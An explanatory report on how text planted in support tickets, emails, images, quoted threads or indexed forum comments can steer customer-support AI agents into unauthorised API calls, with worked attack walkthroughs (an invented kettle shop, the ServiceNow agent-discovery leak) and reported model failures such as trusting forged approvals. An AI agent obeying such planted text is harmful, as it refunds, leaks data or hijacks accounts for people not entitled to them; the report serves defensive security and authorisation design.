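# Unauthorised API calls triggered by injected content in customer-support AI agents

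## How a support agent reads tickets and acts on them

A customer-support AI agent, or support agent, is a language model that handles customers' requests and can call a company's software to act on them. It can answer questions about delivery times, and it can use APIs to look up orders, pay refunds or change account details. APIs are interfaces that let one program read data from another or trigger actions in it. Almost anyone can write to a support agent, and the agent usually has permissions that those people lack. An attacker can therefore plant text in a support ticket, or somewhere else the agent reads, hoping that the agent will process it like a legitimate request and make an API call that nobody entitled to that action asked for.

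Several large software companies sell support agents. Salesforce has Agentforce, Zendesk sells agents alongside its help-desk software, and Intercom renamed itself Fin, after its agent, keeping the Intercom name for its help desk. Salesforce completed its purchase of Fin in September and reported that Fin had more than 30,000 companies as customers and that Fin's agent had an average resolution rate of 76% (Salesforce, 2026).

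Dalley's *Fin Tasks explained* lists jobs that companies can give Fin: cancelling and refunding orders, changing a customer's name or delivery address, helping people who cannot log in, and handling disputed card payments. Tasks were the older format, and since March 2026 companies have built new automations as Procedures, which can connect to outside systems such as the payment processor Stripe and the shop platform Shopify. A company using Zendesk can also write a custom action for any API it specifies. The company that installs a support agent therefore decides what it can do.

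### A shop with five tools

In this invented example, an online shop sells kitchen goods and lets a support agent answer its customers. The agent has five tools, which are functions that the surrounding software can run when the model calls them.

| Tool | Arguments | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | ticket number | Returns the customer's message and the address given with it |
| `look_up_orders` | email address | Returns the orders and customer number under that address |
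| `change_account_email` | customer number, new address | Changes the address that controls login and password resets |
| `issue_refund` | order number, amount | Pays money back to the card used for the order |
| `send_email` | recipient, subject, body | Sends a message from the shop's own address |

The agent needs a credential to use the shop's order, payment and email systems. A credential is a secret, such as a key or token, that one program presents to another to prove that it may connect. The shop has issued a single credential, for a service account that belongs to the agent and not to any customer or employee. The account has access to every customer's records because the shop cannot know in advance which customers will write.

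The shop's policy allows refunds for damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, and only to the person who bought them. The policy is a paragraph in the model's instructions, and no code enforces it.

### One refund, from ticket to API call

A customer named Ruth Adeyemi fills in the shop's web form to ask for a refund because the lid of her kettle arrived cracked. The form creates ticket 7715, which contains her message and the email address she typed, ruth@example.com.

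Customers can reach a support agent through several channels. Zendesk offers its agents on chat, email, web forms and voice, and Intercom's Fin also works over WhatsApp, SMS and Slack. The channel affects how much a company knows about the person writing. A chat window inside a logged-in account can carry proof of identity, while a web form contains only what somebody typed into it. Intercom recommends signed login tokens for its own chat window and warns that without them malicious actors could trigger actions. The tokens do not protect other channels, where Intercom advises one-time passcodes or another secure check before the agent reveals any customer data.

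The software next assembles the model's input. Salesforce (2025) says that companies using Agentforce divide the agent's work into topics and write a description, scope and instructions for each. The agent compares the descriptions with the customer's message and the recent conversation, picks the closest topic, and uses that topic's instructions to decide which actions to run. Variables bring in fields from company records, such as the email address a customer entered before the chat began. A search over help articles or uploaded files adds passages about products and policies.

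For Ruth's ticket, the input starts with the shop's instructions, descriptions of the five tools, and a notice that ticket 7715 has arrived. As the agent works, the input grows to include her message, the help page on returns and her order record. Because these are in the same input as the shop's instructions, the text of a ticket can carry instructions as well as a complaint.

The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. The model executes nothing itself. Software around it turns the request into an API call, waits for the answer, and adds that answer to the model's input so that the model can choose the next step. Ruth's refund takes four rounds:

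1. `read_ticket(ticket_id=7715)` returns her message and the address ruth@example.com.
2. `look_up_orders(email="ruth@example.com")` returns one order, number 48213, for a £34 kettle that arrived six days ago.
3. `issue_refund(order_id=48213, amount=34.00)` returns a confirmation from the payment system.
4. `send_email(to="ruth@example.com", subject="Your refund", body="We have refunded £34 to your card.")` returns a notice that the message has gone out.

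The agent never touches `change_account_email`, though it could have called it at any point.

The surrounding software builds and sends the third call. On Zendesk, an administrator builds an action from inputs, an API call and outputs. The inputs are blanks in a prepared request that the AI fills in, and the outputs are the parts of the reply that go back to the AI. Fin's data connectors use much the same design. In Intercom's *Update Data Connector Request*, a connector has a web address with a slot for something like an order number, a method that specifies whether the request reads or changes data, and a reference to a stored credential. For Ruth's refund, the software takes 48213 and 34.00 from the model's request, writes them into the template, attaches the service account's credential and sends the result to the payment system. The request leaves from a server, not Ruth's browser, and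 the model doesn't need to see the credential.

The values in a tool call can come straight from the customer. In Zendesk's example, an employee asks for the order number, the customer types nine digits, and the AI passes them to the action as an input called `order_id`. Zendesk checks the type of each value and rejects 3.0 where an action expects a whole number. This check catches a garbled order number but not one that belongs to somebody else.

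Refunds commonly need a chain of calls like Ruth's because, as Intercom notes, companies' APIs often have separate operations for finding an order, reading its details and refunding it. Fin finishes each step of a Procedure before it starts the next. In Fin's example refund procedure, ordinary code checks the return window. The kettle shop instead leaves this check to the language model, which has to read the policy, compare two dates and draw the right conclusion.

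Models do not always manage this, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tested support agents that AI coding agents had built from company documents. In this laboratory test, the support agents talked to simulated customers and used API calls to read and change records in a mock ticketing system. Automatic checks then compared the final state of the records with the correct one. Across 15,571 conversations, most failures happened while the support agent was handling the ticket, even though it already had the rule it needed. Customers who corrected themselves partway through caused severe failures in every model. Zendesk similarly warns that its own product may run an action even when the required conditions have not been met. An instruction makes the correct API call more likely but does not guarantee it.

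### Agents that work for staff

The shop's agent deals with customers directly. Other support agents help employees by sorting tickets and drafting replies for them to send. Zendesk's version, auto assist, can set a ticket's status and priority, assign it to a colleague or a team, and look up, cancel or refund a Shopify order. It suggests a reply or an action for an employee to approve. According to Zendesk, its software then carries out the action under the employee's name, and the customer does not know that an AI took part.

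An administrator can mark a custom action as pre-approved, which lets auto assist run it without an employee's approval. Zendesk recommends this for actions that only read data, such as checking a delivery, and for actions whose suggestions employees nearly always accept. It advises keeping a person involved in any action that writes data. According to Zendesk's *Using auto assist to solve tickets*, refunds still need an employee's approval in most cases, and the log does not attribute automatic actions to the employee.

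An agent that never speaks to customers still reads what they write. Auto assist, for example, takes into account all the public comments on a ticket. If the kettle shop used a staff-facing agent instead, Ruth's complaint would still reach the model. The main difference would be that an employee reviewed the proposed refund before it went through, and how much that helped would depend on how closely the employee looked.

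### Whose permissions the agent uses

When an agent makes an API call, the receiving system has to determine what the caller may do. A company can give the agent a service account, as the kettle shop did, or use delegated permission, which limits the agent to what the person it is serving, or the employee running it, may do.

ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, describes two ways to set an agent's permissions. By default, an agent on ServiceNow's workplace software runs as a "dynamic user" and takes on the roles of whoever invoked it, though the builder can restrict those roles further. It can instead run as an "AI user" with its own fixed roles, which ServiceNow suggests for work that needs higher privileges than the requester has. A low-privileged user's request will then succeed where it would otherwise have failed, because the requester's permissions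 no longer limit what the agent can do for them.

According to Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions*, an action invoked by an employee-facing agent runs by default with the identity of the employee who typed the request, while an action invoked by a customer-facing service agent runs with the agent's own identity. Employees have Salesforce accounts whose permissions an agent can use. A shopper typing into a chat box on a public website often has no account, so Salesforce creates a separate "agent user" to hold the access that individual customers do not have.

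That agent user begins with minimal access, and the administrator adds what the job requires, which can be a lot. Salesforce's 2025 guide to building a customer-facing agent uses a fictional medical device maker as its example. It gives the agent the role of CEO, the highest in the company's hierarchy, which opens every record that has sharing settings. The guide also replaces the actions that require a verified customer, to make the agent easier to build and test. It recommends granting real agents only the access they need and points to instructions for restoring verification. A tutorial is limited evidence of how companies configure live agents, but this one is meant for people building their first agent, and it shows how easily trying to get an agent working leads to broad access.

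Zendesk and Intercom leave more of the choice to the company connecting its systems. A Zendesk connection stores a credential, which Zendesk sends with each API call an action makes. Zendesk warns that a connection may have more privileges than the employees or customers who use it. Intercom accepts both fixed tokens, which work like the kettle shop's service account, and dynamic ones.

A company can limit what an agent can do through a service account by adding its own identity check. *Secure Service Agents with Customer Verification* (Ozil, 2025) shows the usual Agentforce method, in which the agent emails the customer a code, the customer repeats it, and the software stores the verified customer's ID in a variable. The company can then force later actions to use that ID, so that a booking, for example, can only be made for that customer. For order lookups, Salesforce recommends fetching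 the verified customer's orders first, then searching only those for the number the customer gave, so that another customer's order number returns nothing. The agent's account can still reach every order, and the protection works only in actions whose builders included it. For Fin, Intercom recommends that the company's own API check whether the customer may see the data requested.

The kettle shop has done none of this. If its agent had worked with Ruth's delegated permission, a request to refund a stranger's order would have failed at the payment system, regardless of the model's response to the ticket. Because the agent uses a service account instead, the payment system receives a valid credential, an order number and an amount, and pays. It cannot tell a refund Ruth requested from an unauthorised one, because both calls carry the same valid credential.

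Delegated permission would limit a staff-facing agent less than the name suggests. Support employees can often open and refund any customer's order as part of their job, and an agent that uses an employee's permissions can do the same unless someone restricts it.

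## How text in a ticket comes to steer the agent

When an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent later reads while working for someone else, security researchers call it indirect prompt injection.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. Early work mostly concerned people who typed hostile prompts into a chatbot themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text where the chatbot will read it, without using the chatbot directly. They tested the attack on Bing Chat, then a live product, and on applications they had built with GPT-4. Text on a web page could influence the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser even when the text was invisible to the person viewing the page. They also expected attackers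 to deliver instructions by email, and warned that retrieved text could control whether and how an application called other APIs.

The definition is a little awkward to apply to support agents, because a customer's ticket can contain both requests the agent may follow and untrusted content. The agent is serving Ruth when it reads ticket 7715, but it works for the shop, and she may direct it only on her own order. If her ticket also stated a shop policy or gave instructions about another customer's account, that part would be untrusted content, even though she is a real customer with a real complaint.

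### Why the model can mistake data for instructions

The model receives the shop's instructions and Ruth's ticket as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. Markers divide the sequence into roles, such as system instructions, user messages and tool results, and developers train models to give some roles more authority than others. But the markers are part of the same input, so nothing enforces the division, and the model may not give them the weight its developers intended.

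David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the typed text separate from the command. Language models have no equivalent, so he prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. He thinks developers may never fully eliminate the risk and should design systems to limit the harm.

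Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role markers affect a model's internal activity. They put the same web text inside different markers and trained a simple classifier called a probe to tell from that activity which marker surrounded the text. They then placed messages written in the style of a user inside the marker for tool results. Across four models, the style outweighed the marker, with the probe rating the text 76 to 88% likely to be a user's and at most 20% likely to be a tool's.

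In a laboratory test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, Ye and colleagues kept the planted command the same and varied the words around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text. The probed models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to the larger models that many companies use.

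Better training might narrow this gap, but Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot guarantee to close it. Suppose an ideal observer sees only the model's internal representation of some text and has to guess whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

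½ × (1 − TV).

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two sets of representations differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the observer is wrong 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues prove that the sets overlap for single tokens, because a word such as "refund" starts with the same representation whoever wrote it. For the representations that the model builds from context, which matter more here, they only assume the overlap. Even if that assumption holds, their theorem rules out a guarantee but still allows a very low failure rate. It also does not cover systems in which something outside the model decides whether a tool call may run.

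### Where planted text gets in

Many of the entry points below appear in *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026), published by the security company Intigriti. Over a few weekends, De Ceukelaire tested live products and earned more than $50,000 in bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. Most of the products are unnamed, and it is not always clear which examples worked on a live product and which are illustrations. The account is good evidence that these flaws exist, but not of how common they are.

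The ticket body is the simplest place to plant text. It is a mistake for a company to assume that anyone who can write to the support desk may set the agent's rules. The fix is to treat a ticket as claims by its sender and, before the agent acts on a claim, to check it against the company's own records. Companies can also misjudge who belongs in a conversation. Some help desks give each ticket its own email address containing a predictable number, so a stranger can send one message to many consecutive addresses and have it added to other people's tickets. Unguessable addresses help, as does refusing messages from anyone who is not already part of the ticket.

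Email creates a different problem because one message can have a formatted version and a plain version with different words. An employee's screen usually shows the formatted version, while the agent may read the plain one. A sender can also make text transparent, which hides it from the employee but not from the agent. The employee and the agent may therefore not have read the same message. The software can address this by passing the agent only the text a person would see, or by holding back any email whose versions disagree.

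With attachments and images, what the agent reads can differ even more from what an employee sees. Greshake and colleagues built an example with the instructions inside a picture. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an image stored on the sender's own server, which can return a harmless picture to an employee and a different one to the agent. The software should fetch the image once, keep that copy and show it to both. It should give any text it extracts from a file the same low trust level as the email the file came with.

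An uploaded file can even pass for one of the company's own records. In one case that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe, the software looked up a file using an offer number supplied by the customer, without checking that it was an offer number. The tester had uploaded a file as a profile picture and could make the agent's tool return it instead of a genuine offer. The developers had trusted the result because a company tool produced it. They could have accepted only identifiers in the expected format and stored customers' uploads where the tool could not reach them.

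A sender can fake an earlier approval in a quoted email thread. Some help desks display quoted lines as separate messages from the people named in them, although the latest sender can type anything there. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire give an example in which a customer writes both sides of such a conversation, the agent mistakes the quoted reply for an internal approval, and a $4,200 refund follows. The help desk should rebuild the history from its own stored messages, and an approval should count only if it is in the system where staff record approvals.

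The agent's help articles can also contain planted text. To answer questions, many agents search an index that a program builds by collecting pages from the company's website. If the program also collects forum comments, a stranger's comment about a discount that does not exist can appear beside official policy, with a citation that looks just as official. Some sites also let users choose a username that puts their profile at the address where the program looks for a site map, so the program indexes the profile every time it runs. In both cases, the company has assumed that every page on its domain is official. It can instead index a fixed list of pages written by staff, reserve the special page names, and record where each passage came from.

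Some planted instructions take effect only when a later message arrives. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an email, apparently from an outside service, containing an instruction for how an agent should handle the next message from that service. They then requested a password reset for the company's account there. The genuine code arrived in the support inbox, and the agent passed it on, following the earlier instruction. Checking each message separately would not have helped much, since the first looked harmless and the second was real. An agent that starts every ticket with a fresh input and never saves a sender's words as standing instructions would not have applied the first message to the second. Login codes should also go to a mailbox that the agent cannot read.

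### When the agent and the mail system disagree about the sender

A support agent that looks up accounts by email address needs to know who sent the email, and in tests, De Ceukelaire found several ways it could get the sender wrong. Some agents trusted the sender's name shown on the message, which anyone can forge. If the agent then copied its answer to everyone on the email, the forger also received the victim's data. The usual fix is for the mail system to check that the sending domain is genuine, but the check covers only the address the mail system looks at.

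An email can carry separate addresses for delivery, for the author shown to the reader, and for replies. In the flaw Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe, the mail system checked the attacker's address and passed the message, but the agent looked up the account under the victim's address and sent the answer to the attacker. To prevent this, the software should look up the account using the address that passed the check, reject emails that name more than one author, and reply only to the address on the account.

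An email from a customer's real mailbox may not express the customer's wishes. Out-of-office replies often repeat the subject line of the message they answer, so a stranger can write a subject line that the victim's mail system then sends to the support desk with valid proof of origin. Domain checks show which mail system sent a message, not whether a person meant it. The agent's software should therefore ignore automatic replies and ask customers to confirm important changes, such as a new login address, while logged in.

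Two programs can also read the same email address differently. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a customer who proved ownership of an unusually written address and still received another person's profile. The mail system ignored part of the address, while the company's API looked up that part as a second address. The company could have stored a customer number after the identity check and used it for every later lookup, which is close to what Salesforce recommends for verified customers.

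One-time codes, which Salesforce and Intercom also recommend, had a related weakness. One agent limited wrong guesses but counted them separately for each way of writing the same address, so the tester got three more attempts by writing it differently. The system should count wrong guesses per account, including those made on a phone line that accepts the same codes.

A model can misidentify an email's sender even when the mail system and the company's software identify it correctly. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) placed text resembling the boundary between two records in the body of an email. A conventional program would parse this as one email from a stranger, but the model could treat it as two, the second apparently from someone the user trusted. The imitation did not have to be exact, because a model interprets punctuation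 by likelihood rather than by strict rules. Choi and colleagues demonstrated related attacks on live coding and browsing agents and reported them to the developers.

The planted text in these attacks does not need to contain an instruction, so defences that look for instructions may miss it. Choi and colleagues argue that agents must keep trusted data, such as an email's sender address, separate from untrusted data, such as its body. For a support agent, that means ordinary code, rather than the model, should check whether the sender matches the account.

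### Requests that look like ordinary business

Early injections often simply told the model to disregard its instructions, sometimes in language no customer would use. Developers can train models to resist such text and use filters to detect it, but David C warns that blocking known phrases does little because an attacker can always find another wording.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a shift in prompt injection attacks towards social engineering, the kind of deception con artists use. Its example is a 2025 attack on ChatGPT reported by outside researchers. Their email looked like routine follow-up from a colleague, listed some plausible tasks, and said that the recipient's assistant had permission to retrieve and submit employee details. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI compares the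 agent to a human support worker who can give refunds and will deal with customers who lie. A filter that screens the agent's input therefore has to detect lies, often without the facts needed to recognise them.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested two injection detectors made by Meta on 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair claimed that somebody had already authorised the recipient's assistant to reply, while the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. The detectors could barely tell them apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test was hard because the detectors were given only the email, not what the user had permitted. A filter that reads only incoming tickets lacks the same information.

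An injection can be truthful. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes laboratory simulations in which text attached to a product steered a personal assistant towards recommending it, without changing any facts about the product.

### Whether injection is unavoidable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting, and extend it from sharing information to taking actions. Their argument has five steps:

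1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on who asked for it, who receives the result, whose interests it affects, what it does and who authorised it.
2. The agent learns some of these facts only from claims that it cannot check.
3. An attacker can make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true.
4. The agent then has exactly the same information in two situations, one where the claim is true and one where it is false.
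5. Whatever policy the agent follows, it must take the action with the same probability in both.

If that probability is *p*, the agent carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. Suppose customers tell the kettle shop's agent that a manager approved a late refund, and the agent can't check. If it accepts 30% of these claims, it will refund 30% of the customers who are lying and refuse 70% of those who are telling the truth.

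The last step is hard to dispute, but it isn't specific to language models, since a human clerk with the same information would face the same trade-off. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that they have not proved that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment, and that a reliable way to verify the claim removes the problem. The "always" in their title therefore depends on the second and third steps, which they defend informally by arguing that attackers can invent new contexts without limit, while each method of verification covers only some of them.

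That is more convincing for a general assistant than for a shop with five tools. The kettle shop's records show who bought the kettle, what it cost and when it arrived, so the agent can check what a customer says about these things. But the records don't show whether the lid is cracked. Ruth and a customer with an undamaged kettle could send identical tickets, and the shop has to decide how much of that fraud to tolerate, as shops did before AI. Changing an account's email address raises a similar problem. The shop can send a code to the old address, but it may be unable to tell a customer who has lost access to that mailbox from a thief.

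So text alone is sometimes insufficient evidence, but models may still be able to separate true claims from false ones when better evidence is available. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tests 19 models on 41 tasks in a simulated company. In one task, a customer's comment on a support ticket says that the company has approved a 20% credit, but a linked staff record says that it has not. A matching task looks the same, except that the staff record confirms the credit. An agent can't get both tasks right from the comment alone, but it can if it checks the staff record.

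Models do not always use such evidence well. In another task, planted Slack messages said that a solved ticket had reopened, but the ticket's history showed no reopening. Sixteen of the 19 models reported the ticket as open, in 47 of 57 runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so every time, even in a run where it noted that the help desk still listed the ticket as solved. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the history and got the answer right in all three runs. The user had asked the agent to look in Slack for recent updates, which gave it some reason to trust the false messages, but Sadon and colleagues had also given it access to the ticket's history, which was better evidence.

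Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacks mix the two kinds of failure. They had one model repeatedly rewrite emails to make an email assistant send a message its user had not authorised. The successful emails most often contained a forged note, supposedly written earlier by the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6, since superseded, identified a plain claim of permission as an injection but treated a forged note as the user's own instruction. A rule that only the user's direct instructions count would have stopped these attacks, but it would also have made the assistant ignore genuine permission in a forwarded email, which is the trade-off their theorem describes.

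Clearer instructions also helped in another of their tests, which had no attacker. A colleague's email contained one request that the agent was allowed to carry out and another, to write to an outsider, that it was not. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases, but never did so once its instructions said that external messages needed approval. The same instruction cut GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%. Some of the failures therefore came from vague permissions, which a company can fix without solving prompt injection.

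### From a planted comment to a proposed tool call

Suppose the kettle shop allows comments under its help articles, and its search index stores them with the articles. A stranger adds a comment to the returns page, worded like a staff note. In it, the stranger writes that before paying a refund, support must move the customer's account to a particular email address, which the stranger controls.

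Ruth then sends her ticket about the cracked lid. The agent reads it, and the software searches the help articles for the returns policy. The software adds the page and the attached comment to the model's input without marking who wrote which part. The agent looks up Ruth's orders and receives order 48213 and her customer number, 3120. It now has a genuine complaint and order, along with what appears to be a rule about the next step.

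The model might ignore the comment or flag it as suspicious. If it follows the comment, its next output is a tool call that did not appear in the ordinary refund:

`change_account_email(customer_id=3120, new_address="returns@example.net")`

Ruth never asked for this change. The stranger did not need to know her name or customer number, because the agent supplied the number from the shop's records. The agent has only proposed the call so far, but the call would pass a check on the type of each value.

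*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats indirect injection as a way around authorisation, and recommends asking what authority untrusted content can cause a system to exercise. At the kettle shop, a stranger's comment can lead the agent to call any of the five tools, using a service account that covers every customer.

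## What makes an API call unauthorised

An API call is unauthorised if it executes when no one entitled to take that action on that resource has requested it. For example, changing Ruth's login address because of the stranger's comment would be an unauthorised call.

A valid credential does not make an API call authorised, because it only identifies the program making the call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* separates authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which decides whether they may have what they request. The kettle shop's service account is authenticated on every call, but nobody at the shop has built an authorisation check.

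### A compiler that served two masters

Programmers met this problem decades before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about 1977, when he worked with the computers of Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared machines. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language. It stored them in a system directory, so Tymshare let it write to any file there.

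Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid and let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds that each fails. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse to write to the system directory either, because some people were entitled to write there. A rule protecting the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have had to update it whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became dangerous only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

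According to Hardy, the compiler overwrote the bills because it had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one it was using. It should have written the statistics with Tymshare's authority and the debugging output with the customer's. The attempt to overwrite the bills would then have failed.

His preferred fix is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not give one to the compiler.

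The kettle shop's agent works much as the compiler did. An order number, like a file name, identifies something but does not show that anyone may act on it. The permission comes from the service account. In a design closer to Hardy's, the shop's software would verify Ruth's identity and then give the agent a refund function that worked only on order 48213, so a planted comment naming somebody else's order could not get that order refunded.

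*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that checks capabilities but ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends cannot prevent a leak to a destination that the agent may use and an outsider can see. For example, the shop's agent must be able to reply to tickets. If it has read another customer's address, checking that it has permission to reply won't stop it from including that address.

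*Authorization Architectures* lists three differences between a compiler and an agent. The agent's decision is probabilistic and depends on its input, whereas the compiler always did the same thing with a file name. The agent's authority may come from a chain of people and programs. And the hostile request arrives inside a document or an email instead of as an explicit command. Nobody can list every sentence that might lead a model to call `issue_refund`, whereas a patient programmer could have inspected every place where the compiler wrote a file.

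Common software for building agents lets developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default it does not check whether the particular values in a call are permitted before running the call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found this in the public source code of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used agent libraries, and of a toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. In a laboratory demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's ordinary code carried out a call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, because the tool existed and the account number had the right format. Mellafe Zuvic does not describe this as a bug in the libraries, which leave the check to whoever builds the agent, and he did not examine what checks Stripe's own servers might add.

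### A condition on the user's permissions

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn the confused deputy into a formal condition. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs, so that (Ruth, order 48213) is in *R* if Ruth may access that order. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target on behalf of a logged-in user and

(user, target) ∉ *R*, but (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

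The condition holds when the user is not allowed to access the target but the agent is. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, and it answers using its own permissions when it should have used the employee's. At the kettle shop, the condition would hold if another customer asked about Ruth's order and the agent looked it up.

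*Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference, reports a month of authorised attacks on two workplace assistants in production use. The assistants carried out actions with service accounts that had more access than the employees making the requests. Delegated permission is the natural fix, because an agent limited to the user's permissions can never do something the user may not.

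### When the user was entitled all along

A test on ServiceNow's software shows what the condition leaves out. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, published it in November 2025. He ran it on the live product, Now Assist, with agents and users he had set up himself, so it was not an attack on a real company.

Costello used two agents that ServiceNow supplies. One categorises support tickets, which it has to read first. The other can read, create and update ticket records. He made both available in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. He also created a user with few privileges, who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. The attack then went as follows:

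1. The low-privileged user filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it.
2. The administrator started the categorising agent on that ticket, which was a routine job.
3. The agent treated the description as part of its task. It lacked the tools to do what the description asked.
4. ServiceNow's software lets agents find others that can help, a feature called agent discovery. Through it, the first agent recruited the record-management agent.
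5. The second agent read a restricted ticket and copied its text into the attacker's ticket.
6. The low-privileged user opened their own ticket and read the restricted text.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator's role and to email the contents of records to an outside address. The attack depended on tools that ran without a person's approval, and on two default settings that put agents deployed to the same channel in one team and let them discover one another. Costello recommends requiring approval for tools that change records or send email, and putting agents in separate teams so that an agent that reads tickets cannot recruit one that rewrites them.

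Both agents ran with the administrator's permissions, so ServiceNow's delegated permission worked as designed but did not prevent the leak. The administrator was entitled to read the restricted ticket and to edit the attacker's. The first half of Siu and colleagues' condition was therefore not met, and by their definition no confused deputy attack took place, even though the attacker had read the restricted ticket without permission to do so.

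The missing fact is who wrote the instruction. In both this test and the kettle shop example, one person asked for the action and a different person was entitled to it:

| Case | Person | Asked for this action? | Entitled to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the restricted ticket | Low-privileged user | Yes | No |
| Copying the restricted ticket | Administrator | No | Yes |
| Changing Ruth's login address | Stranger who wrote the comment | Yes | No |
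| Changing Ruth's login address | Ruth | No | Yes |

A fuller test requires the same person to supply both. An action *a* on a resource *r* is authorised only if there is some *p* such that

*p* asked for *a* on *r*, and *p* may do *a* on *r*.

Here *p* can be either the company or a customer. Ruth never asked the agent to look up her orders, but the shop did in its instructions, and the shop may read its own records. The attacks above work because the software checks that somebody involved has the permission but never checks whether that person made the request.

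*Authorization Architectures* describes the two halves as graphs. A delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and a provenance graph records where each piece of content came from. A system has to consult both when it decides whether to allow a tool call. In the ServiceNow test, a system that consulted only the delegation graph would have approved everything.

Some papers use "confused deputy" more broadly than Siu and colleagues do. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines it as injected content turning an agent's legitimate authority towards an attacker's goal, so that "the agent is authorized; the use is not intended." This definition clearly covers the ServiceNow test. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the term when an agent that lacks permission asks one that has it to act on its behalf. Step 4 is similar, except that both of Costello's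 agents had the administrator's permissions and the first lacked only a tool.

### How the formal framework treats the author

Siu and colleagues do have other ways to catch the ServiceNow attack, because the confused deputy is only one of several violations they define. Their framework treats an action as secure only if it has four properties:

- **Task alignment:** the agent is still pursuing a permitted objective.
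- **Action alignment:** this particular action serves that objective.
- **Source authorisation:** the instructions behind the action came from an authenticated source.
- **Data isolation:** information flows only to people and systems that may receive it.

Two of these clearly fail in Costello's test. Action alignment fails because copying one ticket into another does not help categorise either. Data isolation fails because the copy put restricted text where a person without permission could read it. The full framework therefore correctly classifies the copying as unauthorised.

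Siu and colleagues' treatment of who wrote the instruction is less convincing. They define authenticated sources as users and system processes that are currently logged in. Costello's attacker had an ordinary ServiceNow account. If the attacker was logged in when the agent read the ticket, they count as authenticated, and source authorisation holds. Siu and colleagues do class emails and documents as external content, which could include tickets, but their definition does not settle the question. Being logged in only shows who someone is, so the property would have to require that the author be allowed to direct this action on this resource.

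The formula that combines the four properties also makes source authorisation redundant. It counts source authorisation as satisfied if the source is authenticated *or* the action serves the user's objective. Siu and colleagues reasonably added the second option because a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe wants it to follow instructions from a web page. But the formula already requires every action to serve the objective, so any action that meets that requirement also satisfies source authorisation, whoever wrote the instruction.

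That fits poorly with one of their own examples. A cooking agent is ordering ingredients, and the recipe page contains an instruction to pay with a particular card. Siu and colleagues call this a violation even though the purchase serves the task, because only the user should choose the card. Their combined formula could catch it only through data isolation. The kettle shop could face the same problem if a comment on its returns page contained an instruction to copy refund confirmations to a "records" address. Sending a confirmation is part of handling a refund, and only the recipient is wrong. Data isolation would catch this if the shop had recorded who may receive Ruth's details.

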